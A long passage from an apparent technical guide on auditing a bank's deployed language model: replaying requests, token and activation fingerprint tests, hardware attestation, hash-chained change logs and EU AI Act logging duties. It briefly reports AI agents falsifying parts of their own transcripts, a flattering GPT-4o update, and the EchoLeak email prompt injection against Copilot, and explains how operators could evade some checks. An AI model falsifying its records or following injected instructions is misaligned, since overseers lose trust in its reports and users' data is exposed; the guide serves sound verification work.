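To replay a request is to run it again from the record, normally on a separate machine.

1. *Record.* For each request, the bank saves the identifier, the time, the tokens of the assembled prompt and the answer, the sampling settings and random seed, and the version of the document store.
2. *Build the copy.* The auditor sets up the weights, engine version, settings and accelerator model listed in her baseline, on a machine that cannot reach the bank's live systems.
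3. *Feed in the finished text.* She gives the copy the prompt and the recorded answer together and has it read them without writing anything. This produces activations for every token. She can use ordinary hooks, because no customer is waiting.
4. *Check the copy.* She compares some of its results with numbers from the live service, such as the probe scores in the bank's log.

She does not need to simulate anything in step 3, because the recorded text already contains the retrieved passages and any tool results. Reading text also takes less compute than writing it, and Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. At a hypothetical 20,000 tokens per second, a copy could read a day's 170 million tokens in about 2.4 hours.

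*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running such checks permanently on a separate verification server. Operators can isolate this server and choose its hardware and software for security without slowing the live engine. The server would catch ordinary software faults as well as tampering.

Sometimes the auditor wants the copy to write a new answer, for example to see whether a corrected fee schedule would have prevented a mistake. She changes only the fee schedule, keeps everything else as recorded, and runs the request many times with each version, because a single pair of answers could differ by chance.

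### Mirroring live traffic

In mirroring, the bank's application sends a copy of each incoming request to a second system, but customers receive answers only from the live one. Mirroring lets the auditor see the application handle real traffic, or test a capture tool under realistic load before anyone installs it on the live server. It needs more preparation than replay because the second system writes its own answers and may act on them.

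Suppose a customer asks the assistant to block a lost card and order a new one. If the copy could use the bank's real tools, the bank would order two cards. The auditor therefore disconnects the copy from every tool and has a small program answer its calls with the results that the live tools returned. If the copy makes a call that the live system did not, there is no recorded result, so the program should return a fixed error and log the mismatch. It should not invent a result, such as an account balance, because that could make the rest of the conversation diverge from what the live system would have done. Even tools that only read data should stay disconnected, because each lookup adds load and may leave an entry in the customer's access history.

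The second system should search a read-only snapshot of the document store. If staff edit the live store at noon, the auditor has to switch to a snapshot of the new version at the same point in the traffic, or later requests will get different passages on the two systems.

In conversations with more than one turn, the copy has to use the live conversation as its history at every turn, because a customer's second message replies to the live system's answer. If the copy kept its own history, it might receive "Yes, do that" after an answer in which it hadn't offered to do anything.

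The live application should send the copies without waiting for a response, so a slow or broken test system cannot delay customers. The bank also needs another accelerator and must protect customers' messages on two systems.

### What a copy cannot show

Replaying requests on a copy misses faults in the live cache, such as an overwritten block, and does not show how the live system routes requests. If the bank's application sends some customers to a cheaper model at busy times, a copy containing only the approved model will still behave perfectly. The copy also cannot show whether the live probe skipped requests because its buffer was full, unless the auditor recreates that minute's traffic closely enough to cause the same fault. And because the auditor built the copy from a file, it will not include a change someone made to the weights in the live server's memory.

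A disagreement between the copy and the live record can still be informative. If a customer received a strange answer and a hundred replays of the same tokens on the copy never produce it, the auditor should look for a cause outside the model and its prompt. This reasoning holds only if the copy normally agrees with the live system, so she needs a way to test that agreement.

### Reproducing every bit

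The strictest test is whether the copy reproduces the live system's numbers to the last bit. Cankaya found that this is possible without special settings on the live engine. The operator has to record the number of requests in each forward pass. The other settings needed are already in the auditor's baseline: the accelerator model, the weights in the format in which they run, the software versions and any custom routines, and how the chips divide the work when reading prompts and when writing answers.

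Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Engines such as vLLM can read one customer's prompt and write another's answer in the same pass. When they do, the operator must also record whether the engine was reading or writing for each request, and how long the request's text was. The prefix cache, which is not on Cankaya's list, can also change the order in which the engine adds numbers, so the bank should record how many tokens of each request came from the cache.

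The contents of the other requests in a batch do not affect the result, so the auditor could recreate the batch by replacing other customers' messages with meaningless text of the same length.

The verifier also needs a suitable accelerator. With a 1,134-token prompt, the H100 and H200 produced identical numbers, but the A100, H100, L40S and A40 all differed from one another. For verifiers without the right chip, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chip's rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

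| Accelerator | What the program reproduced | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | The feed-forward part of a layer; the attention part at 4,000 tokens; a full pass through all 36 layers for short texts | No failure in the reported tests |
| L40S | The feed-forward part of a layer, from 100 to 4,000 tokens | No failure in the reported tests |
| H100 | The same part, from 250 to 4,000 tokens | At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one step differed |
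| L40 | The same part, when the chip used Nvidia's open-source routines | With the standard routines, many values differed |

The failure on the H100 came from a proprietary Nvidia routine that Cankaya had not modelled. This failure would not affect an auditor who rents an H100, because the routine gives the same result every time. Some compressed-weight routines add numbers in an unpredictable order, so no record makes it possible to recompute their results exactly. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other makers.

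For this test, the bank could store just a hash of the last layer's vector at the final token, instead of all its activations. That vector depends on almost everything the model computed before it. The auditor recomputes the vector and hashes it, and the test passes if the two hashes match.

Cankaya values this strictness because a dishonest operator could use any tolerance to hide cheating. For example, the operator could serve extra, undeclared requests in the same batches and blame the altered numbers on ordinary rounding. That excuse doesn't work if the recomputation is exact and the list of settings is honest.

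An auditor who replays a run on a different kind of chip can detect only large changes. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 and divided the difference caused by a wrong setting by the ordinary difference between the two chips. The ratio was 21 to 27 for a different compression format and 5 to 10.5 for a different attention routine. It was about 1 for a different batch size, so the auditor could not have detected that change.

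### Accepting small differences

Many operators will not record every batch, and some run several kinds of chip. In these cases, the auditor can compare tokens instead and check whether they differ more than they would between honest systems. She can use the same seeded comparison she used to test her hooks, with the copy's token choices as the reference. Karvonen and colleagues call this comparison Token-DiFR.

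The provider has to supply the prompt, the answer, the seed and the rule for choosing tokens, and the verifier needs the weights. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request, so the bank would only have to set and log it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on about a million tokens for each configuration of three models, including the bank's. It detected four-bit compression within 300 output tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting a KV cache compressed to eight bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Smaller faults take more tokens to detect because a slightly wrong model often chooses the same tokens as the right one, in many cases more than 95% of the time.

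The method averages the shortfalls of many tokens, so its score is useful for judging a batch of answers but of little use for judging any one of them. A fault that affects a few requests can disappear in the average. The researchers did not test the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the main model to check.

If the provider will not share seeds, the auditor can use the copy to calculate how improbable the recorded tokens are. This test needs 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as compression, and a dishonest provider can defeat it. In one experiment, researchers adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its tokens were, on average, as improbable as the honest model's. The test then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

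Spot checks of public services are easy at temperature zero because auditors don't need a seed to reproduce the outputs. But a provider could serve the proper model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one at all other temperatures.

### Fingerprints of activations

The live system can also save a short summary of its activations to compare with the copy's. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the 128 largest values in the last layer's output, with their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. The verifier runs the same text through the copy and checks whether the copy's largest values are close enough to the saved ones.

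*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for hosted models, says TOPLOC can detect a changed model, prompt or number format. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's original fixed threshold misses small changes such as compression, but that TOPLOC detected four-bit compression from very few tokens when they calibrated the threshold for each model. The weakness therefore seems to be in the threshold rather than the fingerprint.

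Their own version, Activation-DiFR, uses a random projection. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same matrix *P*, which shortens an activation vector *a* of 4,096 numbers to perhaps 8. The provider saves *f* = *Pa*, the verifier computes *f̂* = *Pâ* from its own activations, and the distance between the two is

*d* = ‖*f* − *f̂*‖.

A random projection roughly preserves distances, so close vectors stay close. Two output tokens were enough to detect four-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999. For the bank's model, detecting an eight-bit cache at an AUC of 0.9999 took an average of 0.375 bytes per token, half of what TOPLOC needed. The method requires changing the live engine so that it computes and saves the fingerprints.

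Matching fingerprints do not prove that the model wrote the text. Suppose the bank used another model to write answers that steer customers towards its loans. It could then have the approved model read each answer and save the activations. The auditor's copy would read the same answer and produce the same fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues call a match a proof of reconstructability, since it shows only that the activations correspond to the text.

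A provider that runs the approved model on every token while another model writes the text saves no money. This reassures an auditor who suspects the provider of trying to cut costs, but a bank that wanted to influence customers might gladly pay for both models. A test of the tokens is much harder to fool this way, because text from a model built to sell loans would often contain tokens that the approved model would not have chosen with the recorded seed. If every token did match, the customer received the answer the approved model would have given, whichever machine wrote it.

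### Tests that need only the answers

An auditor without prompts, seeds or fingerprints can collect answers from the service and from a copy she trusts, and compare the two collections. Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing. It measures how alike two answers are with a function *k*, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, the test estimates

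MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

One test compares two systems using a measure that is zero if their answers resemble each other as much as answers from the same system do. According to Zhou and colleagues, the test had a median power of 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt, so it would miss a typical distortion about one time in four. Gao and colleagues applied it in mid-2024 to 31 services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights.

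The provider supplies only ordinary answers, but the auditor needs the reference weights and must give the copy and the live system the same prompts. At the bank, the application adds a system prompt and retrieved passages that an outsider cannot see, and a copy without them would fail the test even if the model were correct.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, reduces the answers to a single word. Models are bad at being random in ways peculiar to each. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models through OpenRouter. He compared the distributions of answers *p* and *q* with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common:

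JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2,

where *H* is the entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%. This means that when the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models, or about 1 honest provider in 14, and accepts 7.3% of impostors. A cheaper audit with 16 combinations and 240 questions had an error rate of 9.5% and cost at most a few cents. The test requires a trusted deployment of the claimed model for comparison, and it does not cover models that always reason before answering.

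The method is less reliable when the reference comes from another provider of the same model, with the AUC falling from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Bruckner writes that this is a larger difference than is typical between distinct models, but that overstates the result, because the median distance between different models was much larger. He presents such cases as deviations to investigate, since an authorised compression or an update could explain them.

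A provider could also recognise the published questions and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner expects that rewording the questions would prevent this, but leaves testing this to later work.

### Proving a closed model's computation

A company with a closed model will rarely give an auditor the weights needed to make a copy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a cryptographic alternative. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to particular weights, hidden prompts and sampling rules without revealing them. Hooks record intermediate values while the inference engine runs as usual. Afterwards, a separate program proves that a random selection of the calculations was correct within rounding error. Anyone with the request, the answer and the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

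If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks find an error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, the method guarantees detection only when σ is at least 0.5. A provider could therefore skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this setting because common ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model, affect most of the computation. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, so checking takes about 6.6 times as much work.

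Proofs are slow to make even at the default setting. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a tenth the size of the bank's, took 450 seconds to make on a GPU and about 10 milliseconds to check. In that test the verifier supplied the random seed, which allowed fewer checks. Song has not finished proving that this faster version keeps everything secret. The figures come from Song, the paper's sole author, and the paper does not cover some forms of cheating, including small changes to the output after the provider has run the full computation.

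The commitment shows a customer that answers come from one fixed configuration, but not that a regulator approved that configuration. Someone would still have to check this when the provider publishes the commitment. The bank has little reason to use the method, because its model's weights are public and its auditor can run them herself.

### Why a signed weight file is not enough

Developers increasingly sign their weight files so that users can check where a file came from, but many users run a compressed version made by someone else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a format for running compressed models on personal computers. None of the 198 that contained model files recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and check that it produced the same file.

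For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but details of the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, were missing. The result of zero is partly due to the format, which has no field for these details, so Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. The models' pages had enough information to rebuild only one. The researchers reproduced seven of the eight exactly on ordinary PC processors after supplying two missing details: whether the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into a single rounding step, and which number format the publisher had used for each part of the model.

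Calibration data caused a further problem. The compression program uses this data to determine which weights matter most, and the publisher produces it by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai ran the same model on the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's exactly. Using their own values changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 parts. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's calibration file.

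A signature from the person who compressed the model identifies that person but does not show that the compression was faithful. A verifier also cannot safely dismiss small differences as rounding. Liu and Tsai altered one model so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using changes small enough to pass all their statistical checks. An exact comparison with an honest rebuild would have caught the changes. A rebuild would not help if the original weights were malicious, because the compression would reproduce the problem.

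The study covers one compression program running on ordinary processors, and the bank uses neither. But the bank's live model could also differ from the file the auditor inspects, even without a second file. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, a single start-up option made vLLM compress a model's weights to four or eight bits. If an operator used it, customers would be talking to a different model while the file, its hash and its signature stayed the same. The auditor should look for this option in the start command, and should still check the weights in memory or the model's answers.

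### What hardware attestation adds

An attestation is a signed statement of which software was running. The strongest kind comes from a processor with a secure enclave. The processor hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. An auditor can check the signature and compare the hash with the approved software's hash.

Attestation can connect a file to a running service, which a signature on the file cannot do. It also adds little delay on recent hardware. According to Zhou and colleagues, the protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the bank's H100, slows most language model requests by less than 7%, and the slowdown is close to zero for larger models or longer texts. In Cankaya's tests, his program matched an H100 equally well in protected and normal modes, so a bank could use attestation and exact recomputation together.

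The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker. According to Song, this means trusting the maker's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing. The auditor also has to know what the statement covers. If the processor hashed only vLLM, the approved engine could have loaded any weights. If it hashed the weights too, but the engine accepts new ones over the network, someone could have replaced them afterwards. Customers' requests could also have gone to another machine, so the auditor needs evidence that their connections ended at the attested server.

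Customers cannot turn on attestation from outside. Zhou and colleagues reviewed hardware and cryptographic protections against providers and found that customers could not turn on any of those from outside either. At the bank, switching to the protected mode would require a restart. Attestation is therefore a poor way to begin an inspection, though it is sensible to require it for future service.

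### Choosing a test for the bank

The auditor wants to know whether the model that answers customers is the approved one. Five checks could contribute, at very different costs.

| Check | What it requires of the live service | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the loaded weights with Meta's release | Copying 16 GB from the accelerator | The model before or after the copy |
| Token-DiFR on her planted requests | A logged prompt and seed for each request | Answers to requests unlike hers |
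| Exact recomputation | A record of every batch, and a hash for each request she may check | The honesty of the records |
| Single-token questions | 240 short requests, sent directly to the engine | The verdict, in about 1 audit in 10 |
| Hardware attestation | A restart and a slowdown of up to about 7% | Changes that the attested software permits |

She should compare the loaded weights first. At the hypothetical 25 GB per second used earlier, copying them takes less than a second, and no customer's data leaves the server. If they match the approved weights and no adapter is loaded, the approved weights were in memory at that moment. But the bank could have swapped them in the day before, or could send some customers to another server.

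Token-DiFR covers the rest of the period. Her 300 planted requests, with about 200 answer tokens each, give her 60,000 tokens, far more than the few thousand that Karvonen and colleagues needed for the bank's model. She received the answers as a customer, so the bank cannot rewrite them later. The bank has to give her the assembled prompts, but a false prompt would usually make the answer tokens differ from those her copy predicts. Her copy has to process about 510,000 tokens, which takes less than half a minute at 20,000 per second. The check mostly takes her own time, including time to run an honest copy on the same kind of accelerator and learn how much its tokens normally differ.

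The bank should log a seed for every request, because seeds on only the auditor's requests would identify them as hers. If the bank refuses, she can test how probable the tokens are, which doesn't require the seed. This test is less sensitive, but her sample is large enough for it. She would have to say in her findings that a bank could defeat the test by adjusting the temperature.

She should group the answers by hour and by server before testing them, because a single average over all 60,000 tokens could hide a change that affects only some of them. Suppose the bank sends requests to a compressed model only in the busiest hour, and 15 of her requests fall in that hour. Their 3,000 tokens would be enough to reveal four-bit compression if she tested them separately, but they are only 5% of the total.

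An adapter that acts only on questions about loans could still go undetected, so the auditor should include some loan questions in her test. She should also watch bank staff replay a random sample of real conversations in the clean room, so that no customer's words leave the bank. Exact recomputation requires extra records, which are worth keeping only if the two sides expect to dispute individual answers. An average over thousands of tokens would not settle such a dispute, but an exact match on one answer would show that the recorded model and settings account for every number behind it.

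## Documenting access, changes and removal

An exact match can settle a dispute about one answer only if both sides accept that the recorded prompt, batch size and settings are the ones the live server used. The rest of the auditor's evidence also depends on records. She should write her records for someone unfamiliar with the audit, such as an expert a court appoints two years later, when the bank has replaced the server and nobody remembers the details.

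The stranger has to separate the assistant's own behaviour from the effects of the inspection. Suppose a customer complains of a long wait and a strange answer at 06:14 on the eleventh day of the audit. If the log shows that an administrator was restarting a server then, the restart probably explains the wait but not the answer. To repeat the work, the stranger also needs the actual code, settings and data, rather than a description of them. The custody record for a seized laptop serves the same purposes, but the bank's assistant, unlike the laptop, changes between entries.

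### What to record for each action

For each action, the auditor records the time, who acted, their authority (a contract clause or the bank's written approval), the exact command or a hash of the code, and the component changed or copied from. She also records the expected and measured effects, the data she took, the data her tool dropped, and how to reverse the change.

The auditor should write down the expected effect before anyone acts, because afterwards she could adjust it to match the result. She should also list any dropped data, since a gap in her capture could otherwise be mistaken for a gap in the bank's probe. If nobody can say how to reverse a change, the bank should know that before agreeing to it.

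The auditor should record times more precisely than people usually do. If the clocks on two machines differ by two seconds and each forward pass takes 20 milliseconds, their records are 100 passes apart. She should also note the pass number or the identifier of the latest request where she can.

### A change log for the bank

Suppose the bank rents another H100 for ten days to run a replica, a second copy of the engine with the same model and settings, so that the assistant stays available while an engine restarts with the hook. In the shortened log below, A is the original server, B is the replica, LM is the auditor and PK is a bank administrator. The measurements are invented.

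| No. | Time (UTC) | By | Action | Measured effect | Data taken or lost | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 8, 09:00 | LM | Exports A's settings and a week of engine counters | None | 40 MB, no customer text | None needed |
| 2 | Day 8, 10:15 | PK | Copies the loaded weights from A between two passes | One pause of 0.7 seconds | 16 GB of weights | None needed |
| 3 | Day 9, 06:00 | PK | Starts B without a hook and sends it a random half of requests | Average batch on A in the busiest hour falls from 40 to about 20 | None | Send all requests to A |
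| 4 | Day 9, 08:00, to day 10, 20:00 | LM | Runs the baseline test on B | Test questions evict older text from B's cache | Answers to her own questions | Not possible for evicted text |
| 5 | Day 11, morning | | Hook turned on | No impact | | **Inadequate: see entry 6** |
| 6 | Day 11, 09:30 | LM | Corrects entry 5 | In the full entry below | In the full entry below | In the full entry below |
| 7 | Day 16, 06:00 | LM | Ends the capture on B | None | 249,310 vectors (2.0 GB); 37 requests lost on day 13 while the evidence disk restarted | None needed |
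| 8 | Day 16, 06:20 | PK | Restarts B without the hook | B out of service for 3 minutes, cache erased | None | Not possible for the cache |
| 9 | Day 16, 08:00, to day 17, 20:00 | LM | Repeats the baseline test on B | Result within 1 point of entry 4, the agreed limit | Answers to her own questions | Not possible for evicted text |
| 10 | Day 18, 06:00 | PK | Sends all requests to A and shuts down B | Average batch on A returns to 40 | None | Start B again |

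The replica avoids interrupting customers, but it changes the service. A processes fewer requests in each pass, so some numbers may round differently. The stranger can see from entries 3 and 10 when this could have happened. The hook also captures only B's half of the requests, so to test the claim about *every* request, the auditor still has to match identifiers with probe scores on both servers.

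Entry 5 is nearly useless. "Morning" covers requests from before and after the installation, and "no impact" could mean that somebody measured the effect or that nobody looked. This is the corrected entry:

| Field | Entry 5 | Entry 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Morning" | 06:12:40 to 06:16:05, from the engine's start-up messages; B's clock was 0.3 seconds slow |
| Person | Missing | PK, with LM watching |
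| Authority | Missing | Contract clause 4.2, and the bank's written approval of day 10 |
| Command or code hash | "Hook" | The full start command, and the SHA-256 hash of the hook's code |
| Component | Missing | Server B, output of layer 16, last token of each prompt |
| Expected effect | Missing | From the plan of day 10: an empty cache, less than 2% more time per token, no changed answers |
| Measured effect | "No impact" | 1.1% more time per token than in the same hours of day 10; 0 of 3,000 answers changed in the fixed-batch test |
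| Data taken | Missing | One 8 KiB vector per request, starting at 06:16:05 |
| Data dropped | Missing | None by 09:30 |
| Reversal | Missing | Restart B with the start command in entry 3 |

The auditor leaves entry 5 in place and adds the correction as a new entry. If she overwrote the original, nobody could tell an honest correction from a later invention.

### Hash chains and signed timestamps

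If the bank disputes entry 7, the auditor has to show that she did not change it afterwards. She can do this with a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on all the entries before it.

1. She chooses a starting value *h*₀, such as the hash of the signed contract.
2. She joins the text of entry 1 to *h*₀ and hashes the result, which gives *h*₁.
3. She joins entry 2 to *h*₁ and hashes that to get *h*₂, and continues in the same way.

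For entry *n* with text *e*ₙ, the rule is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ),

where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "joined to".

Suppose she later changes "37 requests lost" in entry 7 to "0 requests lost". The stored *h*₇ no longer matches the text. If she replaces it, *h*₈ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But she has the whole log, and a laptop could recalculate all four hashes in well under a second. The chain protects the log only if someone else has a copy of the latest hash. An outside timestamping service can provide one:

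1. The auditor sends the service the latest hash, which is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the customers.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together with its private key.
3. She keeps the signed result with the log and gives the bank a copy.
4. The stranger recalculates the chain from the entries, checks that the last hash is the one in the timestamp, and checks the signature with the service's public key.

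If everything matches, and the timestamping service's key was secure and its clock was accurate, the log existed in exactly this form by the time on the timestamp. If the auditor gets only one timestamp, on day 18, she could still have rewritten entry 7 on day 17, so she should get one at least every day.

None of this shows that the log is true. If PK left the hook running but wrote that he had removed it at 06:20, his entry would pass every check. A timestamp also shows only the latest time she could have written an entry. She can show the earliest time by including something nobody could have known sooner, such as that day's closing share prices, but this still doesn't show when the action happened.

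An action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. The auditor could also keep two different logs, have both timestamped, and later produce the more convenient one. Sending the bank each day's hash prevents this, because the bank would notice if the final log did not match.

### Checking the log against an outside source

To catch a false entry, the auditor has to compare it with a record that somebody else made. The audited system must not be able to write to that record, or whoever altered the system could alter the record to match. AI agents pose this risk because they can often write to the files that describe their own work. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

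Many companies send their logs to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete old ones. This protects entries after they arrive, but the bank's software still controls what it sends. The auditor gets better evidence from a hosting company's records of restarts, or from the answers to her planted requests.

Suppose the engine's log for day 12 has 98,800 requests and the probe's log has 98,800 scores, but the hosting company's proxy, which forwards customers' requests to the bank, counted 100,000. The missing 1,200 might be questions that an answer cache handled, requests that customers cancelled, or requests that went to a model without a probe. The auditor can't tell which from the totals, but the gap gives her a reason to ask. The hosting company isn't fully independent, because the bank pays it, but a bank employee who edited the engine's log would need help to change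 the proxy's count as well.

### Evidence that keeps changing

An auditor can hash a weights file once and check the file against that hash years later. But document stores, agent memory and configurations change during the audit, so even a hashed and timestamped snapshot records their state at only one moment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list custody of this changing evidence among the unsolved problems of AI forensics.

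If a document store keeps a list of edits, the auditor can check for unlisted changes between two snapshots. For example, she copies the store on day 8 and again on day 18, then applies the edits listed between those days to the first copy. If the result differs from the second copy, somebody changed the store without listing the edit. A match suggests that the list is complete but doesn't prove it, because somebody could have made an unlisted change and undone it before day 18.

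The notes in an agent's memory can change whenever someone, including the auditor, uses the assistant. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording the state of a tool before, during and after an agent uses it. If the bank's assistant kept such notes, the auditor could record them before, during and after each planted conversation. She would then know which notes her own requests had created, and the bank could delete them at the end.

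Configuration changes can affect a system's behavior as much as new weights can. Ezell and colleagues describe a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok that led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who compared only the weights would have missed the cause.

If the bank used a model hosted by another company, that company could update or withdraw it during the audit without telling anyone. To address this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They say the EU's AI Act points towards a need for this but does not define it as a concrete mechanism.

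Without such an attestation, the auditor can save the version name that comes with each answer and send the same few questions every hour. If the answers change by more than the baseline allows, she should note the time, repeat the baseline test and report results from before and after the change separately. She should also ask the provider to keep the old version available until the audit ends.

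She will also need to know what the provider changed. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each new model version, covering the training data, feedback and methods, and any changes to the surrounding software. Their example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users too much. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem together. A log that listed only the most important change would therefore have been little help.

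An update can also make a correct finding obsolete. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. The bank's auditor might write that server A is serving the approved model, and that this finding lapses if anyone restarts A, loads an adapter or changes the routing.

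### Redacting customers' data without breaking the hashes

The log and its attachments may contain customers' names or messages that the auditor has to remove before she shows them to others. If she has hashed each entry as a single block of text, removing one word breaks the chain. She can avoid this by hashing the fields separately. For each field *f* she picks a long random number *r* and calculates

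*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *f*).

She then uses the list of these *c* values as *e*ₙ in the chain, instead of the full text. To redact a field, she deletes *f* and *r* and leaves *c*. A reader can still check the rest of the entry and every later hash, and can see that she removed something.

Without the random number, anyone could discover the value of a short field, such as a four-digit code, by hashing every possible value until one matched.

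The auditor could misuse redaction to hide an embarrassing fact, so she should give a reason for each redaction and say who holds the original. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators more complete ones on request. Brundage and colleagues propose a redacted audit report for the public and a full one for the company's board and sometimes its regulators. The chain's final hash is the same with or without the redacted fields, so readers of either version can confirm that both come from the same log.

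### Ending the inspection

The auditor's changes should not outlast her contract. If a hook or an account is left behind, the hook could keep copying customers' data and an unauthorized person could use the account to get into the system.

1. *End the capture.* The auditor exports the last data, hashes it and records what her tool lost. She does this first because a restart would erase anything still in the buffer.
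2. *Remove the hooks.* Switching them off isn't enough, because somebody could switch them on again. The administrator deletes the capture code, restarts the engine with its original command and compares the installed software with the baseline.
3. *Restore the settings.* These include logging, routing and file permissions. If the bank wants to keep a change, such as logging the random seed, it records the change as its own decision.
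4. *Repeat the baseline test.* At the bank, this means testing A after entry 10, because A is the server customers will go on using. If the result is outside the agreed limit, she looks in the log for remaining differences, which may include the bank's own updates.
5. *Close accounts and revoke keys.* The bank also closes the customer accounts it created for the planted requests, and marks them so that they don't distort its statistics. The auditor then tries every old key and logs each refusal.
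6. *Delete or seal the captured data.* She deletes working copies, including those in backups. If the bank may dispute her findings, she encrypts one copy, gives the key to a third party and sets a date for its deletion.
7. *Report what nobody could restore.* The bank can't recover the text that test questions evicted from the cache, or give customers back the time they lost while A paused. Employees will also remember how the audit worked, which could make the next one easier to anticipate.

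Nobody can prove deletion with a hash, because another copy may exist. If the auditor encrypted the data from the start, destroying every copy of the key makes the encrypted data unreadable wherever it is stored. She must still rely on people's word that nobody kept the key or an unencrypted copy.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The bank may have to keep some of its own logs after the auditor has deleted her data. The AI Act's main logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

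| Provision | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system itself | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |

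According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), all three provisions apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The EU postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The amendments did not change the wording of these logging duties.

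Other laws, especially on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance have to keep the logs with the records those rules already require, so a bank can check those rules for the retention period.

A system already in service when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank introduced an assistant for credit decisions in November 2027 and never changed its design, the logging duties might never apply to it.

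The Act also leaves much of the logs' content unspecified. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor therefore can't assume that a compliant bank has kept full prompts, let alone activations.

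### What developers should keep for investigators

Ezell and colleagues propose much fuller records for AI agents. They want developers and deployers to keep all the inputs and outputs of the model and of each surrounding component, such as filters and the code that builds prompts. They would also record times, anonymised user and session identifiers, and which model or component was involved. They want the records to include the tools the model used, any errors and the model's reasoning, but they note that its written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

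EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates why Ezell and colleagues ask for so much information. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public descriptions do not explain how or why the assistant followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the fix.

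Such logs would contain much of what users wrote. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. As a model, they point to Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They suggest longer periods for riskier uses, including help with financial decisions. They accept that full investigations may be impossible for customers whose contracts forbid storing data, and would restrict who can get such contracts.

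A bank that currently logs no conversations would create a large new store of sensitive text if it adopted the whole proposal. It could reasonably instead keep request identifiers, versions, settings and probe scores for years but delete conversations after 30 days unless a customer complains. If a customer complained on day 45, the bank could still identify the model and settings that produced the answer, but nobody could replay the conversation unless the customer had saved it.
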